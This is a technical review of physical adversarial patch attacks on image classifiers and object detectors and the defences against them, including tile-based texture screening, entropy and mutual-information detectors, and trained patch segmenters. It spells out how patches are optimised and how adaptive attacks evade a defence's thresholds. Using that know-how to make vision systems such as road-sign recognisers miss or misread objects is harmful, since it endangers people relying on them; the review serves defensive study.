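# Defences against physical attacks on computer vision: tile-based methods and patch detection

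## Physical attacks on vision systems and how defences are measured

An adversarial patch is a region of an image, usually a printed object in the scene, that an attacker designed to mislead a computer-vision model. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier (a model that gives a picture one label) label it as a speed limit sign. A printed sheet can make an object detector (a model that draws a labelled box around each person, car or sign) miss the person carrying it. Images containing patches are one kind of adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. Most early work assumed that the attacker could change every pixel of the digital image by an amount too small to notice. A patch attacker can instead change something in front of the camera, without access to the digital image.

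Researchers have since built patches against almost every computer-vision task, according to the review in *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), and have also published many defences. Some defences are empirical, meaning they are supported by tests against particular attacks, and others are certified, meaning they can prove for a given image that no attack within stated limits succeeds.

### How an attacker makes a patch

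The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any values. To find a useful pattern, the attacker normally uses gradients, which show how the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker adjusts the pixels in the direction that helps the attack, then repeats the process. A pattern optimised for a single photograph tends to stop working in the physical world, because the printer shifts its colours and the camera views it from a different distance and angle and in different light.

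Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, handled this variation by including it in the optimisation. At each step, their method, expectation over transformation, applies random rotations, scalings, brightness changes and camera noise to the pattern, then follows the gradient of the average result. To do well on average, a pattern has to work across the whole range of conditions. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture made this way and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another incorrect class in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in only 59 of 100 photographs. They also found that the attacker generally has to change the object's surface more to cover a wider range of conditions.

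Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant of this method to make a sticker that works in any scene. Write A(p, x, l, t) for the image x with patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t such as a rotation. They looked for the patch

p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

that is, the one that makes the attacker's chosen label ŷ most probable on average over random images, locations and transformations. Since the average also runs over images, the attacker need not know the scene in advance and can publish the sticker for others to print. In their demonstration the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99%. This was a white-box attack, meaning that the attackers had full access to the model: they had optimised the patch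 on five classifiers, VGG16 among them. They also tried the sticker on a third-party phone app that they had not designed it for, and there it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They had not optimised its colours for printing, which may be part of the reason.

The other early attack that still shapes the field targeted a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) confined the pattern to a graffiti-like outline on the sign, penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and averaged over synthetic changes and real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles. This produced a few black and white stickers. A classifier trained on 17 common US signs classified the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the lab photographs, which covered 15 combinations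 of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. Stickers made for a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, succeeded in 80% of lab photographs and 87.5% of drive-by frames.

The margins behind these numbers were sometimes thin. From 5 feet at 45 degrees, for example, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. A more important caveat is that the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the stickers produced the intended label in about 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although the classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

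All of these patches are easy to see. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) write that a patch tends to become weaker the harder an attacker tries to disguise it from people. They add that people seldom check the input to most AI-based systems, so visibility may be only a small disadvantage for the attacker.

### Hiding and appearing attacks

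A detector has to find the sign in an uncropped image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the early adversarial signs fooled neither YOLO nor Faster R-CNN, two widely used detectors. The paper attributed this to detectors choosing their own bounding boxes, and not very accurately, so a pattern must keep working when the box shifts as well as when scale, angle and light change.

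Less than a year later, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The version of YOLO that they attacked divides the image into a 19×19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. They designed the attack to lower the highest stop-sign probability in any of those boxes towards the detection threshold, while varying the sign's size, position and perspective. With stickers on the sign, YOLO missed it in 85% of indoor video frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones. With a full printed poster over the sign, it missed it in 85.6% and 72.5%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, which was not used to design it, in 85.9% of indoor frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones.

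This is a hiding attack, in which the detector fails to report an object that is there. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object that is not there. The names come from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which tested hiding attacks on stop signs, cars and monitors, and appearing attacks that imitated stop signs, people and traffic lights. Eykholt and colleagues call these "disappearance" and "creation" attacks in their work on detectors, and had only preliminary results for creation attacks. A patch against a classifier only changes one label to another.

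A patch can hide objects it doesn't touch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch that works anywhere in the image and makes YOLO miss the other objects, reducing its mean average precision (a detection score explained below) from 65.70% to 0.02%. Brown and his co-authors had expected a detector to identify a toaster patch as a toaster and process the rest of the scene normally, but this does not hold for patches aimed at detectors. Attackers have also begun using patterned clothing and signs with written words, which do not fit easily with the assumptions that follow.

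### The standard threat model

A threat model states the limits on the attacker: the size, shape and number of patches, where they may lie, and what the attacker knows. Let x be the clean image and P a grid of the same size that holds ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere. The attacked image is then

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ x″,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x″ is any image the attacker likes. The first term keeps the original picture outside the patch, and the second puts the attacker's content inside it. Write A(x) for the set of all attacked images x′ that the permitted choices of P allow.

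The formula places no limit on x″, so all the restrictions are on P. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) allows one square patch anywhere in the image and assumes that the defender has a conservative estimate of its size and that the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. Later papers make similar assumptions about the patch. *CertMask* (2025) assumes a rectangle of known size at an unknown position, and *MRCert* (2026) assumes a single contiguous square by default. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that an attacker who controls a square can leave some of its pixels unchanged, so a proof against the square also covers every shape that fits inside it.

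The usual case is a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image. The patch covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. Its left and top edges can each sit in 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 places, which gives 193² = 37,249 positions. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues count 2^24,576 possible contents for each position, since each of the 1,024 pixels carries 24 bits of colour. A computer can check every position but cannot check all the possible contents, so a guarantee has to come from an argument that covers them together.

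A sticker on a wall does not take up a fixed share of the image, such as two percent of the pixels. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of certified defences by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, notes that a patch may take up more of the image as a vehicle drives towards it, and that a capable attacker might put up several.

### What the numbers measure

Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so the randomly cropped stop signs above have two rates. In video, researchers commonly calculate the rate over frames. In the road-sign study, Eykholt and colleagues counted a photograph only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly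 from the same distance and angle, so that ordinary mistakes did not inflate the rate. However, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) observes that real-world assessments of attacks are usually limited and qualitative.

For a defended classifier, the starting point is clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that it gets right. What a user would most like to know is its accuracy under attack, meaning the share of images, with true label y, for which

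f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

Nobody can compute this directly for a realistic model. A tester substitutes the most damaging x′ that some particular attack happens to find, and if a better attack exists, the resulting figure is too high. A certificate errs in the other direction. Certified accuracy counts only those images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof exists, and some of the remaining images may be safe without anyone being able to show it. Hence

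certified accuracy ≤ true accuracy under attack ≤ accuracy measured against any one attack.

Suppose a defence classifies 75% of images correctly under one attack and is certified correct on 60%. Its true accuracy under attack lies between those two figures, and only the 60% is guaranteed against a stronger attack that the certificate covers. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged.

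Chiang and colleagues developed the first certified defence against patches, which can cover 2^24,576 possible patch contents at once. For one patch position, they replace each pixel inside the patch with the interval from 0 to 1, then compute lower and upper bounds, layer by layer, on every value the network could produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, no content at that position can change the answer. The image is certified if this holds for every position. The bounds are loose, training takes a lot of computation, and the method never scaled to high-resolution images.

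Certificates come in two strengths, which *CrossCert* (2024) sets out formally. Certified recovery guarantees that the defended model returns the same label for every x′ in A(x) as for x. Certified detection guarantees only that an attack which changes the label raises an alarm. With detection alone, an attacker can still force the system to raise alarms constantly. *PatchCleanser* argues that this is a serious problem for a driverless car with no human to take over. *PatchCensor* (2021) argues for settling for detection because, if the patch covers the part of the image that identifies the object, there may be nothing left from which to recover the label.

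Both kinds of certificate concern the stability of a prediction, and its correctness can be checked only on images with known labels. Certified accuracy is therefore measured on a test set, and it estimates how well the defence would perform in use but doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any new image. Detection methods also raise false alarms on clean images, and a fair measure of clean accuracy has to count these as errors. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues named three papers that had not done so as of December 2022.

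Object detectors need a different score because one image may hold many objects. Average precision (AP) runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there. AP@0.5 counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Benchmarks such as *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compare defences by the detector's AP under attack.

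### Adaptive attacks and misleading gradients

Tests can greatly overstate a defence's robustness if the attack doesn't take the defence into account. Chiang and colleagues showed this by retesting two early defences on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Local gradient smoothing damps areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and digital watermarking blanks out areas to which the model's output is unusually sensitive. Classifiers with these defences kept 78% and 56% accuracy respectively against an ordinary gradient attack with a 42×42 patch, but only 14% and 13% when the attack took the defence into account. The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, and so was a good deal weaker than the one in the standard threat model.

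An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in order to defeat it. Non-adaptive tests can be very misleading, often because of how the defence affects gradients. If a defence rounds or thresholds pixel values, tiny changes to the input have either no effect or an erratic effect on the output, so the attacker's search stalls even though harmful patterns still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced the problem to steps without a usable derivative, randomness in the defence, and very long chains of computation that make gradients vanish or explode.

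They also showed how to get around obfuscated gradients. When a step has no usable derivative, the attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward direction but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. The approximation can often be "output equals input", because a cleaning step returns an image close to the one it received. Chiang and colleagues broke digital watermarking this way. For a randomised defence, the attacker averages over many random draws. Of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

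A paper's results are suspicious if a single-step attack beats one that takes many steps, if attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with it, or if an attack fails on some images even when it is allowed to change them without limit.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all thirteen of the later defences they examined, although nearly all had come with adaptive tests. A common fault in those tests was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without refitting it to the new one. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Both studies dealt mainly with small changes spread over the whole image, but the retests by Chiang and colleagues give little reason to think that patches are different. The strength of the evidence that an empirical defence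 withstands adaptive attacks therefore depends partly on how hard its developers tried to break it.

### Ways to defend

The most direct approach is to find the patch and remove it. A defence may check the image tile by tile for unusual texture, use a detector trained on example patches, or look for abnormal activity inside the vision model. It then blanks out or repaints what it finds. Most of these defences are empirical. A false positive deletes part of the real scene.

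Another approach limits a patch's influence by having the model classify many small tiles separately and take a vote. A patch can change only the votes of the tiles it touches, so if the majority is large enough, the patch provably cannot change the result. However, each tile carries little information, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

A defence can also make copies of an image, each with a different possible patch position masked. One copy must then be free of the patch, and the defence has to identify which one. This method works with almost any classifier and supports certificates, but in the survey of certified defences, Xiang and colleagues put the computation needed by the best-performing methods at 10 to 100 times that of an undefended model.

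Finally, developers can train the model on attacked images until it gives correct outputs, as *PBCAT* (2025) does for object detectors. This adversarial training adds no extra step when the model is in use, but it gives no proof that the model is robust, and its success depends heavily on the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with another mechanism were less robust than adversarial training alone.

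## Screening an image tile by tile for unusual texture

An optimised patch usually looks unlike the scene around it because it tends to have many sharp edges and clashing colours. Several defences exploit this difference without learning from examples of patches. They cut the image into tiles, compute a score for each tile from its pixels, and darken, smooth or repaint the tiles with abnormal scores before passing the image to the vision model. Most need no access to the model, so a developer can add them to an existing system without retraining it.

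### Sharp changes between pixels

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ abruptly. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, start by computing the size of the change at each pixel, where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions:

‖∇x(a, b)‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² ).

This is the gradient of the picture itself, and differs from the gradient of the model's output that an attacker follows. LGS rescales the values so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest 1, which gives a map g. It cuts the map into 15×15 blocks that overlap by 5 pixels, keeps the blocks whose average exceeds 0.1, and sets g to zero everywhere else. Finally, it damps the image:

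T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg),

with λg capped at 1. At λ = 2.3, the strongest setting they reported, a pixel in a flagged block turns black if its g is above about 0.43, and smoother pixels lose less. The block step is there because damping the whole image would also remove detail from the objects that the model has to recognise.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS with the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, placing the patches near the border so that they rarely covered the object. A 42×42 patch, about 2% of the image, cut the undefended classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS restored it to 70.9%. With a 60×60 patch, accuracy was 0.8% without LGS and 69.4% with it.

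They also tested digital watermarking, an earlier defence by Jamie Hayes. It needs access to the model to find the sensitive areas it blanks out, and on a clean image these areas often belong to the object itself. Its accuracy was 52.8% on clean images, lower than the 67.7% it reached under the 42×42 attack.

### Including the defence in the attack

These results came from attacks that ignored the defence, or at least did not fully account for it. In the retests mentioned earlier, Chiang and colleagues used the same classifiers as the original papers and first reproduced most of the published robustness. They then optimised the patches with the defence in place. Accuracy under attack fell as follows:

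| Patch size | LGS, ordinary attack | LGS, informed attack | Watermarking, ordinary attack | Watermarking, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52×52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60×60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

An ordinary attacker looks for the patch that maximises log Pr(ŷ | x′), where x′ is the attacked image and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. This optimisation does not account for the defence T, which then alters the image. An informed attacker maximises log Pr(ŷ | T(x′)) instead. Features that T would erase no longer help, so the search moves towards patterns that T leaves unchanged or that still work after T damps them.

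Naseer and colleagues replaced the defence with a simple approximation when computing gradients, and found LGS the most resistant of the defences they compared. Chiang and colleagues instead computed gradients directly through the multiplication by 1 − λg. The threshold used to select blocks has no usable derivative, but the gradients from the multiplication were enough to guide the search.

The same idea works against any defence with a known score S and threshold τ. The attacker can subtract a penalty such as c · max(0, S − τ) from the objective, where c sets how much evading the defence matters relative to fooling the model. The patch only has to score below τ, even if it looks unnatural in other ways. A good score therefore can't be lowered without making the patch much less effective.

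### Entropy and links to the surroundings

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, chose entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. If a share pᵢ of the pixels in a window has the value i, the window's entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A window of one colour has H = 0, and a window in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common has H = 8 bits.

Jedi slides a window across the image and builds a heat map of entropy. According to pseudocode in *SpaNN* (2025), it then derives a threshold from this map and from the entropy of clean images, and discards everything below it. The remaining high-entropy areas may cover only parts of the patch, so an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input) fills in the rest of the shape. Jedi then repaints the whole region.

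The argument for using entropy is that an attacker can avoid sharp gradients more easily than high entropy. Entropy depends only on which pixel values occur and how often, so rearranging a patch's pixels into smooth shading would remove most of the sharp edges without changing the entropy. To lower the entropy, the attacker has to use fewer values or use them less evenly, which makes it harder to create a pattern strong enough to override the rest of the scene. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), even naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, have high entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi finds 90% of patches on average and still detects adaptive realistic patches that fool other defences.

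This makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. A pattern in two flat colours has at most 1 bit of entropy, however sharp its edges. The stickers that fooled the stop-sign classifiers were black and white. Camera noise and uneven light would raise the entropy in a real photograph, but perhaps not to that of a typical colourful patch.

*PAD* (2024) relies on two other properties, which its developers argue hold whatever a patch's appearance, shape, size, location or number. One is that the content of a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD measures this with the mutual information between neighbouring windows X and Y:

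I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p(x, y) is how often the pixel values x and y occur together and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs on its own. The result is zero if the values in one window reveal nothing about those in the other, so low values are suspicious.

A patch also tends to differ from the rest of the picture in image quality. PAD compresses the image again as a JPEG and computes the difference, D = |x − JPEG(x)|, since areas with different histories tend to change by different amounts. It then combines the maps for the two properties and uses a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of regions, to turn the rough high-scoring areas into a patch-shaped area, which it fills with black.

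The recompression test makes most sense for a patch pasted into a digital file. When a camera photographs a printed patch, it compresses the patch and the scene together, so any difference in D must come from texture or print quality. PAD's developers nevertheless report that it also worked in physical tests.

### Looking for the odd tile out

A defence can also compare the tiles of an image with each other and look for outliers. Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Anomaly Unveiled*, tested whether patches stand out in this way by computing each tile's Mahalanobis distance,

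d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where x is the tile written as a list of pixel values, μ is the average tile, and S records how the values normally vary together. The distances formed two separate humps, with the tiles on the patch much further out than the rest.

The defence finds tiles with unusual texture by clustering. It slides a 40×40 window across the image in steps of 8 pixels and passes the segments to DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that starts a cluster wherever enough segments lie within a set distance of each other, then extends it through chains of close neighbours. The defence treats segments outside every cluster as anomalies and replaces each with its own average colour.

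They tested patches from 38×38 to 50×50 pixels on 10,000 ImageNet images. With the ResNet-50 classifier, the defence raised accuracy from 38.8% to 67.1% against the smallest version of Brown et al.'s patch, and from 4.5% to 67.4% against the largest. On Caltech-101, an easier dataset, it raised accuracy from 49.2% to 76.5% against the smallest patch.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that kept the mean and spread of the patch's colours close to those of random fragments of clean images. The patch no longer stood out by Mahalanobis distance, but it lowered accuracy only from 78% to 67%. This is some evidence that making a patch blend in weakens it. However, the attack matched only two summary statistics and did not optimise against the clustering itself, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attack fitted more closely to it.

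Running time matters if the defence has to work on a camera or a small robot. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) is designed for such devices. It splits the image into chunks of 50 pixels and computes the mutual information between each chunk and its immediate neighbours. Using only the neighbours instead of the whole image reduced the time for this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

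An isolation forest then picks out the unusual chunks, using a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data in two. Outliers are the items that end up alone after few splits. Standard isolation forests split at random, but PatchBlock uses splits that separate the values well, which takes fewer steps. PatchBlock then simplifies the suspect chunks with singular value decomposition, which approximates a table of numbers by its strongest patterns, and keeps 85% to 90% of their information.

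PatchBlock reports abnormally high mutual information in patch regions, whereas PAD looks for low values. Both can be right, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either window. A window of clear sky therefore scores close to zero with its neighbours, while a busy patch can score high. PatchBlock looks for unusual values without fixing in advance whether they should be high or low.

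On a laptop, PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy against Brown and colleagues' patch from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean images. It took 0.07 seconds per image. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, it took 0.32 seconds, over four times as long as the classifier. The delay matters less if the processor cleans one batch of images while the graphics chip classifies another. In a comparison by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Jedi took 1.13 seconds per image and PatchBlock took 0.32.

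For person detection on larger images, PatchBlock needed 1.38 seconds on the Nano. A car travelling at 20 mph covers about 12 metres in that time. On the INRIA pedestrian images, the reported improvement was from 14.28% to 92.86%. These percentages correspond to 2 and 13 out of 14, which suggests a very small test set. The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, but the tests used only existing attacks that were not designed to defeat PatchBlock.

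### Several patches at once

Tile screening has an advantage over defences that assume a single patch, because it scores every tile anyway. Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, use total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels i and j:

TV = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂.

The defence cuts a 224×224 image into 64 blocks of 28×28 pixels and computes this score separately for red, green and blue. A block is suspect if its score exceeds Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which 25% and 75% of the blocks fall. (The printed pseudocode reverses this comparison.) The defence then blanks out the suspect blocks, and a generative network repaints them.

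Sharma and colleagues tested six classifiers on 100 images, with one to four patches that each covered about 5% of the picture. The average numbers of correct answers were:

| Defence | No patch | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 41.5 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| LGS | 66.8 | 58.2 | 43.7 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| Total-variation resurfacing | 66.8 | 61.7 | 49.7 | 37.3 | 22.8 |

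Resurfacing does best under attack, but with four patches it still gets only about 23 of the 100 images right. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to how much of the scene four patches hide and how hard it is to repaint. The threshold probably contributes too. Each patch is about 50 pixels wide and can touch nine blocks, so four can touch 36 of the 64. Q₃ then comes from blocks containing patch pixels, which raises the threshold and lets some of the patches through.

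An attacker could also design a patch whose total variation stays below the threshold. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only on patches that score above it, and they did not test such an attack.

Filtered-ViT, by Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, filters every pixel and does not flag tiles. It replaces the colour of pixel i with a weighted median of the colours around it:

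x̂ᵢ = argmin over z of Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖z − xⱼ‖₂.

The weights wᵢⱼ are larger for neighbours that are close, similar in colour, or important according to the model's attention map. The filter does this for windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and blends the results. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small squares, then classifies many partial views of the filtered image and combines the answers by voting.

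Filtered-ViT reached 46.3% robust accuracy against four patches that each covered 1% of an ImageNet image, compared with 31.2% for Smoothed-ViT, a similar system without the filter. Against a single 4% patch, the gap was much smaller, at 36.7% compared with 35.3%. The size of the filter's windows may explain this. More than 3 pixels inside a patch, even the widest window contains only patch pixels, so the filter can only replace patch colours with other patch colours. On a 224×224 image, a 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide, and nearly half of its pixels lie within 3 pixels of its edge, compared with only about a quarter in a 4% patch.

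For the 46.3% figure, Khanal and colleagues require the correct label to win the vote by a margin, so it is not simply the share of attacked images that the system got right. They calculate the margin from how many views one patch can touch, which does not prove that the defence withstands four patches. They placed the patches only in the corners and did not describe an attack that took the filter into account. Their "clean" accuracy varies from 85.1% to 67.5% with the number and size of the patches, although clean images contain none, and they do not explain why.

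### False alarms on ordinary textures

Foliage, brickwork, lettering and patterned fabric also have sharp edges and varied colours, so a texture score cannot fully separate them from patches. A developer can make the defence gentler, but then it removes less of the patch. In the tests by Naseer and colleagues, lowering λ from 2.3 to 1.5 reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points, but it also reduced accuracy under the 60×60 patch from 69.4% to 55.7%.

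Tile size involves a similar choice. When Sharma and colleagues used 7×7 blocks, the defence masked many harmless details, and accuracy on clean images dropped considerably. With 112×112 blocks, the patch filled too little of each block to stand out. Their preferred size of 28×28 suited the patches in their tests, so the method still depends on a rough guess about patch size, although it requires no assumption about the number of patches.

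Comparing tiles only with others in the same image can still cause false alarms, because even a clean image has a most unusual tile. According to its pseudocode, PatchBlock treats a fixed share of the chunks in every image as anomalies, so it always alters something. It simplifies those chunks instead of blanking them out, which limits the damage. *Anomaly Unveiled* gives only one clean accuracy per classifier, not separate figures with and without the defence, so it is unclear how much its false alarms reduce accuracy.

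Street scenes are especially difficult. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD on high-resolution driving images. PAD sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches, and it often missed the real patch or found only a small part of it. On images from the KITTI driving dataset, the attack's success rate rose from 38% to 51% after PAD processed the images.

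*SpaNN* adapts Jedi to reduce false alarms. The model classifies the image before and after the suspect area is repainted, and the system raises an alarm only if the label changes. This prevents false alarms from textured areas, such as a busy hedge in the background, unless repainting them changes the label. The check requires a second run of the model.

### Random tiles for face recognition

A face recognition system can refuse a suspicious image and ask the person to try again. Xie, Luo and Lu (2023) use this option in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*. They cut the face vertically and horizontally through two random points, which gives nine tiles of varying size. A small network enlarges each tile to 224×224 pixels and estimates whether it contains part of an attack. The number of suspect tiles needed to reject a face is adjustable,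 and they set it to one. Unlike the defences above, this one learns from examples of attacks.

The tile-based detector was trained on 1,834 faces, with attack patterns covering either the forehead, like a hat, or the area around the eyes, like glasses. The patterns were added digitally, so the tests did not include printing or a camera. On 526 other faces, the detector caught every attack aimed only at the face-recognition model. A network that processed the whole face did about as well, so cutting the image into tiles made little difference against these attacks.

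The two kinds of detector performed differently when the attacker knew the strategy but not the exact network. Whole-face detectors then let through between 3% and 47% of attacks, depending on the network and the type of attack, while detectors using random tiles let through at most 3.8%. To get past random tiles, an attacker has to make every tile look harmless at once, without knowing where the image will be divided.

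When the attacker had full access to the detector, 100% of hat attacks and 99% of glasses attacks got past the whole-face version. Fixed tiles let through 95% of hat attacks and 69% of glasses attacks. Random tiles did best but still let through 59% and 37%. These last two figures may be too low, because Xie and colleagues do not describe averaging the attack over many random tilings, which is the usual way to attack a randomised defence.

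## Trained patch detectors and what is done with the patch they find

A developer can train a network to detect patches instead of choosing a texture score by hand. Most of these networks train on example patches and may miss patches that look different. A few train mainly on clean images and flag whatever looks unfamiliar. How much harm a false positive causes depends on what the system does with the flagged region.

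### Adding a patch class to an object detector

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adds a "patch" class to the detector YOLOv2. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs n + 5 numbers: four for position and size, one for confidence that the box contains an object, and one for each of n classes. The modified detector, Ad-YOLO, outputs n + 6. The rest of the network is the same, so the defence adds almost no running time. Ad-YOLO leaves the image unchanged and, when it works, draws one box around the person and another around the patch on their chest.

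To collect examples, Ad-YOLO's developers made patches that hide people from YOLOv2, retrained YOLOv2 on images containing those patches, and then attacked the retrained model. They repeated this cycle three times. Patches made against different models looked quite different. The developers ran five attacks on each of the four resulting models and saved ten snapshots per attack, for 200 patches in total. They trained Ad-YOLO on ordinary images and on pedestrian photographs with 160 of these patches pasted in.

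The extra class reduced the AP for people on clean INRIA pedestrian images only slightly, from 88.1 to 86.9. With the 40 held-out patches on unfamiliar images, Ad-YOLO's AP was 77.8. Ji and colleagues also designed new patches against each model with full access to it. These patches reduced YOLOv2's AP to 33.9 but Ad-YOLO's only to 80.3. In photographs of two scenes, printed patches hid people from YOLOv2 but not from Ad-YOLO, though Ji and colleagues did not report a success rate for this test.

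The tests may overstate how well the defence works, for two reasons. First, the held-out patches could be snapshots from the same attack runs as the training patches, and Ji and colleagues note that patches made against the same model differ relatively little. Second, the full-access attack lowered the confidence that a box contains any object. Ad-YOLO treats the patch as an object, so the attack was probably optimised partly to hide the patch. An attacker who only wants to avoid being detected as a person doesn't need to hide the patch, so an attack on the "person" score alone might have done better.

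### Predicting the patch pixel by pixel

A system that removes the patch needs a more exact outline than a bounding box. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network, the segmenter, to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. Their defence, *Segment and Complete* (SAC), then extends the marked pixels to a full patch shape, fills this shape with black and passes the image to an unmodified object detector.

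The segmenter first learned from 50,000 images containing 100×100 patches designed to fool the detector Faster R-CNN. This gave little protection against an attacker who knew about the segmenter and could aim at it too. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they attacked the segmenter during its own training. If PS is the segmenter, M the true outline of the patch and A(p, x, l) the image x with patch p at location l, they repeatedly looked for

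p̂ = argmax over p of L( PS(A(p, x, l)), M ),

where L measures the error in the predicted outline. The segmenter then trained on these difficult patches and on clean images. The object detector plays no part in this stage, which makes the search cheaper.

The following scores are the detector's mean AP@0.5. The attacks used one 100×100 patch and took the defence into account.

| System | COCO photographs | xView overhead images |
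|---|---|---|
| No attack, with or without SAC | 49.0 | 27.2 |
| Attack, no defence | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter after the first stage | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| Segmenter after both stages | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| Full SAC, with shape completion | 44.0 | 22.1 |

SAC scored 45.0 on COCO against an attack that ignored the defence, so an attacker who knew about it lowered the score by only one more point. Local gradient smoothing fell from 35.2 to 15.9 in the same comparison. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of getting gradients through SAC's thresholds and reported the most damaging one, which is better evidence than testing a single adaptive attack. They also used the segmenter unchanged with another detector, SSD, which scored 38.8 under attack and 44.4 on clean images.

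### What the shape-completion guarantee covers

An attacker who can't hide the whole patch from the segmenter may still hide part of it. Shape completion deals with this by assuming that the patch is, say, a square. Let M̂ be the segmenter's output and d(M̂, M) the number of pixels at which it differs from the true outline M, counting both missed pixels and false alarms anywhere in the image. For a patch of s×s pixels, SAC guarantees that the completed mask covers the whole patch if

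d(M̂, M) / s² ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the developer sets. SAC considers every s×s square in the image, keeps those that differ from M̂ by at most γs² pixels, and masks all of them. The true patch is one of the squares it considers. If the segmenter's error is within the tolerance, SAC keeps that square and so masks the patch.

For a 100×100 patch and γ = 0.1, the segmenter can be wrong about up to 1,000 pixels. The proof does not guarantee that the error stays within this limit, and an attacker will try to push the error above it. The proof also does not cover what the object detector does with the blacked-out image, so SAC as a whole is an empirical defence, with one proven step.

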